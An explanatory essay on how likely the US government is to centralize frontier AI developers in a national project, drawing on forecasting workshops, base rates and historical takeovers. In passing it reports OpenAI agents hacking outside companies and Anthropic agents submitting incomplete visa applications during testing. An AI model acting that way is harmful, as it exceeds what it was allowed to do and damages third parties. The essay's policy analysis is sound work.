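# How likely a government is to centralize frontier AI developers in a national project, and what the decision depends on

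## What the question asks and where matters stand

In writing on AI policy, a national project is an effort to build advanced AI in which a government decides on the training and gets the resulting model. The United States had no such project at the frontier in early December 2026. Private companies train the most capable American models, decide when to start and stop each training run, and sell access to the models. Centralization would bring the frontier training of at least two of the leading companies under one government authority. Several writers and one congressional commission have predicted or urged a move in this direction. The question is how likely centralization is and what would lead a government to choose it.

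A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that trains models at or near the highest level of capability. There are few of them. In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually top the rankings, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models. China has DeepSeek and Alibaba, among others. The leaders are close in capability. In November 2026, the newsletter writer Zvi reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one index of general capability and trailed it by three points on another. A government that took over only one of the two companies would leave a nearly equal developer in private hands, so the question concerns several developers at once.

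### What training takes, and why a government might want control of it

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called model weights, and training is how those numbers are set. The developer's software feeds the model text, code and images, measures how badly it predicts them, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. In a later stage, the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a faulty program. A scoring procedure grades each attempt, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

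This takes specialized chips that do such arithmetic in parallel. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, write that frontier training requires many thousands of them, and the chips need data centers and a lot of electricity. Developers also need good data, including practice environments for the later stage, and staff who know how to keep a large run from failing. The staff also know secret methods that let one team get more out of the same chips than another.

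A government could control some of these inputs more easily than others. It can find, guard, or seize a data center, but it cannot compel engineers to work willingly. It keeps control of model weights only while they are secure, because anyone who copies the file has the model.

Barnett and Scher note that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo moon program each took about half a percent of US economic output in their peak years. The US economy now produces a little over $30 trillion a year, so a national AI project on that scale would cost more than $150 billion a year.

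Barnett and Scher expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic weight. In the extreme case, a government would seek a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that no rival could resist the country that held it. A more immediate worry is the theft of model weights. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies, which would give it fuller access to frontier models than the US government has. This is his judgment of what is possible, not a documented theft. Officials may also want to stop terrorists from getting AI help with biological weapons. They have also had reason to ask how well developers control their own systems since OpenAI agents hacked outside companies in July 2026.

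Each of these motives can also lead to something other than a takeover. An agency that wants to use a model can buy access to it, and an agency that fears theft can require better security. Centralization becomes attractive when a government wants something it can't get by buying or regulating, such as exclusive use of the best model or the power to decide what to train next.

### Where the question comes from

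The best-known official call for a national project came on November 19, 2024, in the annual report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that the report contained 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commission defined as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. Hyperdimensional's *questions unasked and unanswered*, a newsletter essay on the report, described the commission as well respected in Washington and said this was the one recommendation that filled every AI policy researcher's phone with messages.

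The commission asked Congress to give the executive branch broad multiyear contracting authority, with funding, to pay leading AI, cloud and data-center companies to pursue the goal. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the government's highest priority rating for defense orders. Suppliers must fill DX orders before lower-rated and unrated ones.

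These instruments are milder than the name Manhattan Project suggests. Multiyear contracts would let the government commit to paying private developers for years, and a DX rating would give their orders priority for scarce equipment. Neither would transfer a company to the state or, by itself, let an official order or forbid a training run, although a contract could specify a model to be delivered to the government. The commission stressed partnership between government and industry and offered no specific investment plan. Congress could have adopted the whole recommendation and still left the developers competing with each other, with more funding.

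Barnett and Scher, by contrast, oppose the race. Their May 2025 agenda lists about 400 research questions under four scenarios. They favor one of these, an internationally coordinated halt to frontier development. In "Light-Touch", private companies carry on much as they do today, and in another scenario countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage. In the "US National Project", the government takes increasingly direct control over domestic development and works to stop other countries from advancing. This last scenario draws on earlier writing, including a 2024 forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Barnett and Scher ask how likely such a project is to centralize domestic or international frontier developers, and what the decision would mainly depend on.

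They think the answer matters partly because absorbing other developers could speed the project up and lengthen its lead, leaving more time for caution. Centralization might also be crucial to keeping government in control of society, since advanced AI could give its owner powers that states have so far reserved to themselves, including the use of force. If the time to centralize comes, it will probably be rushed and chaotic, so they say someone should work out the method beforehand. Elsewhere they mention that a government wanting to slow development later might also benefit from having fewer developers to coordinate.

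Even so, they call the national-project strategy very dangerous and unlikely to reach its stated goals. They worry that a government racing to build systems far smarter than experts would have little time to notice that something had gone wrong, and that other countries would respond with an arms race, sabotage or war. Their ratings of the scenarios show the tradeoff.

| Risk, as Barnett and Scher rate it | US National Project | Light-Touch |
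|---|---|---|
| Humans lose control of the AI | High | High |
| Misuse, for instance by terrorists | Low | High |
| War | High | Mid |
| Lasting bad outcome, such as entrenched authoritarian rule | High | Mid |

The ratings are the two researchers' own judgments. They rate a national project as reducing misuse but raising the risk of war and tyranny, and as doing nothing to reduce the danger that concerns them most.

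More important for a forecaster, they say they discuss the strategy because they think the US government is likely to pursue it. They give no probability or date. Their scenario is also broad, covering full nationalization, a new government laboratory, a public-private partnership and the backing of one favored company. Some of these would not count as centralization as defined here. In their question about centralization, they assume that the project already exists. Someone forecasting from the present has to estimate both the chance that a project begins and the chance that, if it does, it brings in at least two leading developers.

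In their agenda, Barnett and Scher expect the government to begin by funding computing infrastructure, restricting chip exports and helping companies with security. They note that some of this was already happening in 2025. A full national project, or some softer version, would come later.

### US policy as of December 2026

Washington is still near the start of that sequence. None of the main federal measures of 2026 puts private frontier training under government command.

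In June President Trump signed a national security memorandum directing the security agencies to adopt AI faster and to adapt the best commercial and open-source technology for their missions, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) adds that he wanted deeper partnerships with AI companies, and that agencies are to protect frontier models and the data centers behind them from foreign adversaries. In these accounts the government's role is to buy and protect AI, which presupposes that someone else trains it.

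The Genesis Mission comes closest in name to a national AI effort, but it is a science program, led by the Energy Department and meant to speed up research with AI. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, reports that by July 22 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it and chosen 278 projects from over 5,000 applications. That is about $18 million a project, and the whole commitment is around a thirtieth of what a single peak year on the Manhattan or Apollo scale would cost now. An opinion column, Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), values the computing power that leading developers have promised to the mission at $2.4 billion, without giving a source. If that figure is right, companies are lending capacity to a government program, which is far less than handing over their training runs.

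On September 29, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (which later reports list as SpaceX) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with Trump at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan centered on independent audits and internal controls, and concludes that the United States will stick to self-regulation. The executives also promised to meet regularly to set best practices for the industry, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it is voluntary and sets no penalty for breaking it, though a company that did so would be embarrassed and might anger the president.

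Five days later, on October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force named for his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the defense undersecretary for research and engineering. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, and former AI czar David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director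 Jay Clayton* (2026).

The Force coordinates federal policy and has 120 days to report to the president on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible downsides of too much regulation. That is a much smaller job than running a national project, though the heads of intelligence and defense sit on the Force, as they might on a committee that ran one. Counting from the announcement, the report is due on February 1, 2027. Stan, in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), puts the deadline at February 12 by counting from the first official meeting on October 15, when the members adopted a charter.

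At the October meeting, the members divided the work. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Michael leads a committee on incident reporting, Kupor one on critical infrastructure and Ferguson one on law enforcement, while Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, took charge of carrying out the accord. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing. NDTV notes that, according to the White House, the members discussed no new laws or rules.

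The strongest power under consideration is a legal duty to report. According to Hindustan Times, the charter calls for a study of whether developers should have to tell the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to get around safeguards. Clayton has pointed to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve as models for managing risk, both of which supervise firms that stay in private hands. In an October 17 interview reported by MeriTalk, he said Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat". He also described telling Anthropic to help repair the damage after its agents submitted incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. Such an instruction gives an official influence over a developer after the event, but the company still decides on its next training run.

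The newest development is a December 3 meeting between members of the Force and the six signatories. According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. They "will aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by the January date. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that still calls the accord nonbinding but says the meeting gave it more heft. The government has obtained deadlines, but the companies do the monitoring and choose the auditors.

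Congress may go further. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has criticized the Force for lacking a durable strategy with congressional authorization, and her party won both chambers in the November midterms, with at least 250 House seats and 56 in the Senate by Wiblin's count. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a bill Trump opposes would need many Republican votes. Wiblin thinks some measures could attract them, including mandatory incident reports to Congress and a requirement that companies secure their weights before they train more powerful models. The security requirement would come closest to government control of training, because a company would have to meet it before starting its next run. The company would still choose the run, pay for it and own the result.

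## Defining the event to be forecast

Whether the nationalization of AI looks certain or remote depends on what the word means. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) uses it broadly. Kalash thinks most democracies are unlikely to seize OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, but argues that nationalization usually starts with smaller steps such as shareholdings, subsidies, export controls and dependence on government contracts. By that definition it "has already begun". The US government owns part of the chipmaker Intel. India supports domestic AI companies with public money and computing power, and may take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI. If nationalization means state ownership of the companies that train frontier models, no leading American developer has been nationalized.

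Under Kalash's broad meaning, there is nothing to forecast. Ownership alone is also a poor test, because a government can direct a company's training without owning the company, and can own shares without directing anything. A usable definition has to specify who decides on training and who ends up with the model. It should also let people who disagree about AI policy agree afterwards on whether the event happened.

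### Two tests for a government-led project

The clearest definition so far comes from a 2025 forecasting workshop, described in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. The organizers asked six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy about a government-led project to build advanced AI. To count as leading the project, the government has to do two things:

- decide whether and when to start and stop developing the model, and
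- acquire the finished model, so that it decides how, or whether, to use it.

For a project to count, the government must have formal authority to start and stop the work, though a company can choose the training data and supervise it from day to day. The company can also keep a copy of the model, but the government must have its own copy that it is free to use as it sees fit, not just the power to regulate how the company uses the model.

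The organizers give two examples that each fail one test. In the first, the White House receives a daily report on a leading company's training run and can force the company to stop if the president is worried about safety or security. The president never steps in, and the company finishes and releases the model. The government has some control over training but never acquires the model. In the second, a law requires companies to give the government a copy of any model with certain features, such as military importance, but officials play no part in training.

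The organizers add that a government with both powers could qualify. Each power alone looks like ordinary regulation, and Congress could grant them years apart, so a national project under this definition might begin without anyone announcing it.

The definition mentions both starting and stopping a run, but the organizers' only objection to the White House example is the missing model, which suggests that the power to stop a run is enough to count as control. A safety regulator that could halt runs in an emergency would then meet the control requirement for leading a national project. For forecasting, it is better to require that officials both decide whether a run starts and have the power to end it.

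The workshop's question also concerned a particular system, which the organizers call AIR-10: an AI that makes leading research teams ten times faster at improving algorithms and designing new kinds of model. In principle, an experimenter could test whether a system qualifies by randomly assigning teams to work either for ten weeks without any AI released after 2022 or for one week with the new system. Judges who didn't know which teams had used the new system would then compare the quality of the research. If nobody runs this experiment, a panel of experts would decide.

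The organizers told participants to assume that someone in the United States develops the first AIR-10 by December 31, 2035, and asked for the probability that a government-led project builds and acquires it. The average answer was 34 percent, but that is not the probability of a government takeover in general. The outcome would count as a "no" if a company built AIR-10 by itself and the government took over the company a month later, or if a government-led project came second. The forecast doesn't apply if AIR-10 hasn't arrived by the end of 2035, whatever the government has done to the developers by then.

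### Five forms a project could take

The organizers divided government-led projects into five forms and asked participants whether any were missing. Nobody proposed another.

- Consortium: the government coordinates two or more laboratories in one centralized project, or merges them into a single body.
- Private contractor: one company voluntarily signs a contract to develop the system and carries out the whole project.
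- Government laboratory: one government laboratory carries out the project from beginning to end.
- Nationalization: one private company begins the project, and a government laboratory takes it over and completes it.
- Legal compulsion: the government uses a legal instrument, such as the Defense Production Act (DPA), which lets the president direct private production for national defense, to make one company develop the system.

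A laboratory counts as a government laboratory if an agency owns most of it, or if officials make up most of its management or board. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory qualifies because the Energy Department owns it, although a private partner operates it. Nationalization can mean transferring a whole company, just the project's staff and equipment, or just the partly trained model's weights.

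A project counts as contracting rather than compulsion if the company agreed to the work without a legal order. This holds even if officials used political pressure to get the company to sign, or if the government later forces it to put the work ahead of its other customers. A company that signed because it feared losing all its government business would therefore count as a voluntary contractor in the forecasts.

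The forms also distinguish between nationalizing one company and nationalizing several. If the government nationalized two companies and merged them, the organizers would call the result a consortium. The estimate for nationalization therefore leaves out some cases of public ownership, including the most extreme ones.

The consortium is the form closest to centralization, because it is the only one that brings several laboratories together. But any two laboratories are enough to form one. A project that joined Anthropic to Lawrence Livermore would be a consortium, even though OpenAI and Google would still be competing with it.

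### Growing control without a project

Government control could also grow without a single national project. Cheng and Katzke (2024) expect the US government to gradually tighten its control over developers as AI becomes more important to national security, a process they call soft nationalization. They list thirteen groups of policy levers, most of which range from mild to severe. The workshop's organizers call their analysis thoughtful but deliberately non-probabilistic.

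Government oversight of AI developers could begin with monitoring and inspections and lead to permanent liaisons inside the companies. Officials might first advise a company's leaders, then take seats on its board, and eventually appoint its executives. Rules on training could first require companies to report large runs, then to get approval for them, then to hold a license, and could finally ban such runs. The government could require reports on the use of computing power, cap that use, or allocate computing power centrally. It could also set rules on security clearances for researchers, secrecy, cybersecurity, customers and permitted uses. Government ownership could grow from a minority stake to a full buyout.

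Cheng and Katzke consider a consolidated government project, which is at the far end of these scales, unlikely. They expect American policymakers to believe that removing competition would slow innovation and endanger the country's lead. Some of the companies are worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI laboratories are closely tied to the rest of the business, so separating or buying them would be very difficult. Shareholders would lose heavily and fight the move in court and in Congress. Above all, Cheng and Katzke think the government could meet nearly all its security needs by combining milder measures, and would turn to full nationalization only as a last resort.

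Three scenarios illustrate the approach. In the mildest, foreign governments lure away American researchers, and the US government restricts where key researchers may work and travel. In the middle one, China develops swarms of AI-controlled drones in 2029, and the US government responds by requiring developers to devote substantial resources to military AI, putting its representatives on their boards, and introducing permits for advanced chips. In the most severe, a biotech startup's AI technique makes it easy to design bioweapons, and the government buys the company and bans private work on the technique.

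The middle scenario is the hardest to classify. It would affect every leading developer, but it doesn't specify whether officials decide when the main training runs start or whether the government can use the resulting models freely. The severe scenario includes a full takeover of a biotech startup, but no frontier developer changes ownership.

The case against consolidation is strongest against public ownership and weaker against a consortium built on contracts, which would need no buyout and would pay the companies for their work. The objection about competition still applies to a consortium, because two rivals that train together are no longer competing, whoever owns them. Whether milder measures would be enough depends on what the government wants. It can require safer data centers, but most of the listed measures would do little to give it sole use of the best model.

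Governments already use some of the milder levers in most regulated industries, so calling them any kind of nationalization exaggerates the change. Other levers could together amount to more than Cheng and Katzke's term suggests. Suppose Congress required a federal agency's approval for every large training run, let the agency end a run, and gave the government the right to use each finished model as it liked. The government would then pass both of the workshop's tests for every leading developer at once, even though each company kept its owners, staff and offices.

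### Four levels of control

The workshop's question concerns one AI system, and soft nationalization is a trend with no finishing line. Estimating the chance of centralization takes events defined by how many developers come under government control. Four levels serve the purpose:

- Level A: the government commands one developer's frontier training and gets the resulting model.
- Level B: the government does this, through one authority, for two or more leading domestic developers.
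- Level C: the government reaches level B and also bars other private frontier training in the country.
- Level D: the government reaches level B and brings at least one foreign developer into the same project.

Level B is centralization. Level A requires that the training run meant to produce a developer's most capable model meet both of the workshop's tests, in their stricter reading. If the Pentagon pays a company for a specialized military model while the company trains its flagship as before, the government has not reached level A.

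A developer is "leading" if it trained a frontier model in the year before the government took control, so taking over two weak companies would not count as centralization. "One authority" means a single agency or a body created for the purpose. If the Pentagon commanded OpenAI's training and the Energy Department separately commanded Google's, there would be two cases of level A. As in the workshop's definition of nationalization, the project needs to take over only a company's training team and its resources, or the unfinished model. A government laboratory that reached the frontier by itself would put the government at level A but not level B, since every private developer would still be independent.

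The workshop's organizers judge a developer's nationality by who makes its main decisions and who owns the resulting intellectual property, not by where its data centers are. Adding China's DeepSeek would therefore bring a US project to level D, but adding an American company that trains a model in the Persian Gulf would not, because that company is still domestic. The levels apply to other governments too, so China would be at level B if one Chinese authority commanded the training at both DeepSeek and Alibaba and got the resulting models.

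The forecast also needs a deadline, and using the workshop's date of December 31, 2035 makes comparison easier, although the levels don't depend on anyone building AIR-10. Neither an announcement nor an order that a court has suspended counts. A training run still under way at the deadline counts if officials already control it and the government has a binding right to the model.

Because the levels are nested, their probabilities have to fit together. Level B can't happen without level A, so

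P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

The last term is the chance that a government that commands one developer also brings in another by the deadline. This is close to Barnett and Scher's question about centralization, although some of their versions of a national project would fail the two tests.

Levels C and D both require level B but don't require each other. A US project might include OpenAI, Google and a French company while Meta went on training independently, which would satisfy D but not C. C would occur without D if the US government shut down all private frontier training at home and had no foreign partner. Neither can be more likely than B, and because they can occur together, adding their probabilities can overstate the chance of getting at least one. If B had a 20 percent chance, C 8 percent and D 5 percent (invented figures), the chance of at least one of C and D would be between 8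 and 13 percent, depending on how likely they are to occur together.

### Sorting real and proposed measures

Applying the levels to particular measures shows how far most of them are from centralization.

| Measure | Does the government decide on training? | Does it get the model? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary safety accord of September 2026 | No | No | None |
| Order restricting access to a finished model | No | No | None |
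| 10 percent share without votes | No | No | None |
| 50 percent share with votes | In part: it may be able to block a run | Not through the shares alone | None |
| Priority order for computing power | No | No | None |
| Compulsory contract with one developer for its top model | Yes, if the contract says so | Yes, if the contract says so | A |
| Chip monopoly serving a project with one developer | Yes, for that developer | Yes, from that developer | A |
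| Chip monopoly serving a project with two or more leading developers | Yes, for those developers | Yes, from those developers | C |

The White House accord fails both tests, because it gives officials no say over individual runs and no claim to the models.

The government interfered more directly in June 2026. *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled access to its most advanced Mythos and Fable models to comply with an export control directive, and later got clearance to restore it. In the same month the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, according to a source quoted in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026). These interventions were serious, but they concerned who could use the models. The companies had made their own decisions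 about training and kept the models.

Owning shares in a company can give a government a lot of power over it or none. *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) reports that the government's stake in Intel, nearly 10 percent, is passive and came without board seats. A similar stake in an AI developer would give the government money if the company did well, but no control over training.

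Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, a June 2026 bill, would go much further. Roll Call (2026) reported that it would impose a one-time tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, could use the voting shares to block corporate decisions it considered harmful, according to Columbia Gorge News. Sanders's *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* also calls for equal government representation on each company's board.

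The government might end up with less than half. American Action Forum, a policy group, describes the tax as 50 percent of a company's outstanding equity, paid in newly issued shares. If a company with 100 shares issued 50 more, the government would own 50 of 150, or a third, and the other shareholders could outvote it. The company would have to issue 100 new shares to give the government half. With exactly half the votes, the commission could probably block a training run but could not order one against the other owners' wishes. Owning shares also would not automatically give it the right to use the model.

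The bill is still closer to centralization than its place in the table suggests, because it would give one federal body votes in every large developer. If a later law added the power to order training runs and a right to the models, the government could go straight from no level to level B.

A priority order for computing power could delay a company's next training run, but the company would still decide what to train and would own the result. If the government instead forced a developer to accept a contract for its most capable model, and that contract let officials decide when to start and stop training and gave the government the finished model, the government would be at level A.

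A monopoly on chips is the most powerful measure in the table. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests that the government might use the DPA to direct so much computing power to its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. That would amount to a ban without nationalizing the companies, though Hastings-Woodhouse notes that it is contested whether such measures are feasible, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

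If the project served by the monopoly included two or more leading developers, it would reach level C. If it included only one favored company, it would remain at level A because the other developers would have lost their chips without joining the project, even though the country would have only one frontier project left. If the project then took over the training teams of at least two leading developers, it would reach level C.

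## Finding base rates in past American cases

Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases. The set of cases is called a reference class, and the choice of it can largely determine the estimate. Advanced AI is very expensive, so it can be compared with US technology megaprojects, most of which the government led. It can also be compared with earlier AI systems, most of which private developers built. The base rate for a government-led project is 78 percent in the first comparison and 23 percent in the second.

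Both figures come from data that Bill Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney prepared for the workshop described in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. They treat a shared feature as relevant if it might plausibly correlate with the outcome. High cost qualifies because few private companies can pay for a very large project, while the month a project started does not. Advanced AI has several relevant features, so they used five reference classes.

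### Thirty-five innovations in five classes

For each class, the two researchers started from someone else's published list, which limited their freedom to pick convenient examples. The general-purpose technologies come from a 2005 book by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, the ambitious technologies from a 2021 report by Tom Davidson, and the dual-use technologies from a 2014 review of Canadian research policy. The megaprojects come from Brian Potter's database of infrastructure costs, and the past AI systems from a collection of notable models by the research group Epoch AI.

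They then removed innovations that other countries had developed or helped to develop. This excluded the railway, electricity and the automobile, and also the Human Genome Project, which the US government did much to fund and lead. They checked each of the 35 remaining innovations against the workshop's two tests for a government-led project.

| Class | What puts a case in it | Effect the researchers expected on government leadership | Government-led share |
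|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Many uses across the economy | Lower, because private developers can profit | 40% |
| Ambitious science and engineering | A serious field was explicitly trying to build it | Higher, because the payoff is uncertain | 63% |
| Dual-use technologies | Both beneficial and harmful uses | Could go either way | 57% |
| Megaprojects | Cost more than 0.1% of US economic output | Higher, because the government has more money | 78% |
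| Past AI developments | American, historically significant, over 1,000 citations | Lower, if AI stays on its private path | 23% |

Consortia and private contracts were the most common forms of government-led project. A simple average across the classes gives a 77 percent chance that the military or an intelligence agency controls such a project.

The classes are small, and they overlap. If each case is a yes or no, the classes must contain at least 5, 8, 7, 9 and 13 cases to produce the five percentages (for example, 2 of 5 is 40 percent, and 5 of 8 rounds to 63). Those minimums add up to 42, but there are only 35 innovations, so some must belong to more than one class. In a class of nine, changing one case's answer moves the share by 11 percentage points.

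The citation rule for past AI also makes government projects harder to find, because researchers can't cite a classified system. This probably matters little, since companies clearly built most of the leading AI systems of recent years, and one or two secret projects would not change that.

### Three ways to combine the classes

With equal weight on each class, the average is

(40 + 63 + 57 + 78 + 23) / 5 = 52 percent.

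A forecaster who thinks AI's own record matters most might give it half the weight and split the rest equally among the other four classes:

0.5 × 23 + 0.125 × (40 + 63 + 57 + 78) = 41 percent.

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* comes with an interactive tool that lets users set their own weights. When all weights are equal, the tool gives 59 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 21 to 88 percent.

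The tool's figure is higher than the plain average because the tool adds up the effects of features instead of averaging classes. It uses linear regression, which estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the chance of government leadership while holding the others constant. It then predicts that chance for a technology with all five features.

In a simpler example with invented figures, the government leads 30 percent of ordinary technology projects, 70 percent of megaprojects and 10 percent of AI projects, and no past project was both a megaproject and an AI project. Being a megaproject then adds 40 points, and being an AI project subtracts 20. Adding both effects to the ordinary rate gives an estimate of 30 + 40 − 20 = 50 percent for an AI megaproject, while averaging the two classes gives 40 percent.

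Adding the effects assumes that high cost pushes an AI project toward the government as strongly as it pushed a moon program. Few past projects, if any, were both historic AI systems and megaprojects, so the data can hardly test this assumption. The tool also estimates five effects from only 35 cases, so its interval is wide enough to be consistent with almost any opinion.

There is good reason to doubt the assumption. Governments have led very large projects partly because no private company could pay for them, but private investors are paying for AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* puts federal spending on nondefense AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, and private American investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024. The comparison leaves out defense and mixes two years, but the private figure is about 33 times the federal one, so it would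 still be larger even if both were well off.

If cost no longer keeps private developers out, megaprojects deserve less weight, and 41 percent is a better estimate from the data than 59 percent. The four classes other than past AI happen to average 59.5 percent, so adopting the tool's figure gives about the same estimate as ignoring AI's own record.

### A separate count with a lower rate

A separate historical study put the base rate at 28 percent, using Anderson-Samways's older list of innovations from 1886 to 2023. The list covers general-purpose, ambitious and dual-use technologies and has no separate class for megaprojects or AI.

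The study treated the US government as in control if it could make at least half of the important decisions about development and use. Where several parties shared the work, the study gave partial credit, such as one-third for the electronic computer. The government's total came to 7.7 out of 27.5.

The choice of cases accounts for part of the gap with the workshop's figures. The older list includes foreign inventions, such as the automobile, that the US government never had a chance to control. Each of these lowers the rate but provides no evidence about what the government does when the developer is American.

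The study also found that the government controlled 35 percent of the innovations made during the world wars and the Cold War, compared with 19 percent in other years. It controlled 38 percent of the innovations that would cost over $1 billion today, after adjusting for the size of the economy, compared with 24 percent of cheaper ones. Government control showed no clear decline over time.

Only eight of the cases were expensive, and three of those were government-controlled, so the difference by cost is weak evidence. The wartime difference rests on more cases, and many of the wartime projects were explicitly connected to a war or the Cold War. But the wartime split also separates most of the 20th century from other times, so something other than war could explain the difference. The study's illustrative estimates are a 30 percent chance of government control if the United States and China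 spend ten years in a cold war, and 20 percent if they stay at peace.

Contractors completed only 1.67 of the 7.7 government-controlled innovations, or 22 percent. The study and the workshop classified people differently, so this figure doesn't necessarily contradict the workshop's finding that consortia and private contracts were the usual forms. The study counted those who built the atomic bomb as working mainly for the government, even if they had other affiliations, so the 22 percent doesn't show that the government usually worked without private firms.

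The base rate also depends on which moment counts as the invention. The older list counts the airplane as private because the Wright brothers did not work for the government, although military orders later dominated much of the aircraft industry. By the same rule, AI would already count as private, even if the government centralized its development in 2030.

### What happened when Washington took control

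Both lists record who developed a new technology. Centralization would mean taking command of work that several private companies already do, and few American examples of this involve new technology. TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization* (2026) sorts federal interventions since 1791 by strength and by whether they responded to economic distress or a national security threat.

The federal takeover of the railroads in the First World War is the closest precedent for central command of a private industry. Hanna's *History of Nationalization in the US* says the railroads employed two million people and were critical to the economy when the country entered the war in April 1917. The competing companies couldn't handle the war freight, and loaded cars jammed the lines to the eastern ports. President Wilson took control at the end of December, and a new federal agency ran the lines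 as one system.

The government controlled the whole railroad industry for a little over two years, but the owners kept their property. Congress promised them a yearly rent based on their average operating income over three earlier years, and they got the lines back in March 1920.

The Manhattan Project began without an industry to take over. In 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter that Leo Szilard had drafted, warning President Roosevelt that Nazi Germany could be building a new kind of bomb. The Army took charge of the American effort three years later and relied on contractors. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory. The government paid the contractors' costs, plus a one-dollar fee for DuPont, and it owned the plants and the bombs.

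In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission, which took control of that project's plants, laboratories, equipment and staff, according to an opinion piece excerpted by OODA Loop. The piece treats the commission as a warning against nationalizing AI, because the commission put weapons ahead of cheap electricity. For forecasting, it matters more that a wartime emergency project became a lasting government monopoly.

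In peacetime, the federal government has more often stepped in when companies failed. Contrary Research's *Intel and the Rise of US Tech Nationalization* describes how the government created Conrail after several major northeastern railroads collapsed in the 1970s. It wanted the trains to keep running, and no private buyer would run them. Conrail absorbed the bankrupt freight lines and remained federally owned until the government sold it in 1987. The old companies received securities in Conrail and spent years in court arguing that they deserved more.

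Airport security is an exception to this pattern. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress replaced private screening contractors with a federal agency, which still does the job. But the government mostly had to hire screeners, and did not need to buy valuable companies or master a technology that only those companies understood.

Roosevelt also seized meatpacking and petroleum plants during the Second World War, often because of labor disputes. Truman seized steel mills in 1952, but the Supreme Court found the seizure unlawful, as Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* notes.

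Most of these takeovers followed a war, a business failure or an attack. The federal government never took over a thriving industry in peacetime because its product had become too powerful in any of these cases. A financial crash among AI developers would look more like Conrail, but a rescue could give the government shares without control of training.

The government has also had the option of making goods itself. *Public Factories* (2026), a law article, finds that federal, state and local governments have regularly owned plants to supply important goods, including weapons, steel and medical products. The AI equivalent would be a government laboratory, but creating one would not by itself centralize the frontier developers.

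A base rate for takeovers must also count the industries that Washington left alone. Suppose, for illustration, that it took command of four whole industries in the 110 years since 1917, and that the economy always had 50 industries of comparable size. That would be 4 takeovers in 5,500 industry-years, or about a 0.7 percent chance that an average industry is taken over in the nine years to the end of 2035. AI's chance should be well above average, because few industries matter as much to the military. Still, the example shows how much the estimate depends on whether we count new technologies or existing industries.

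### How well the past fits AI

One workshop participant pointed out that none of the 35 cases was a nationalization partway through a project. The true rate could still be above zero. At a rate of 8 percent, for example, a set of 35 independent cases would contain no nationalization about one time in 20. The absence is also weak evidence about what the government would do with a leading private project, because many of the cases had no such project to take over.

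Another weakness is that many of the cases are old. More than half of the innovations on the older list date from the world wars and the Cold War, and some of the others are even older. A workshop participant said there had been relatively few government-led technology projects since the Cold War ended. The older list shows no clear decline, but it has too few recent cases to rule one out.

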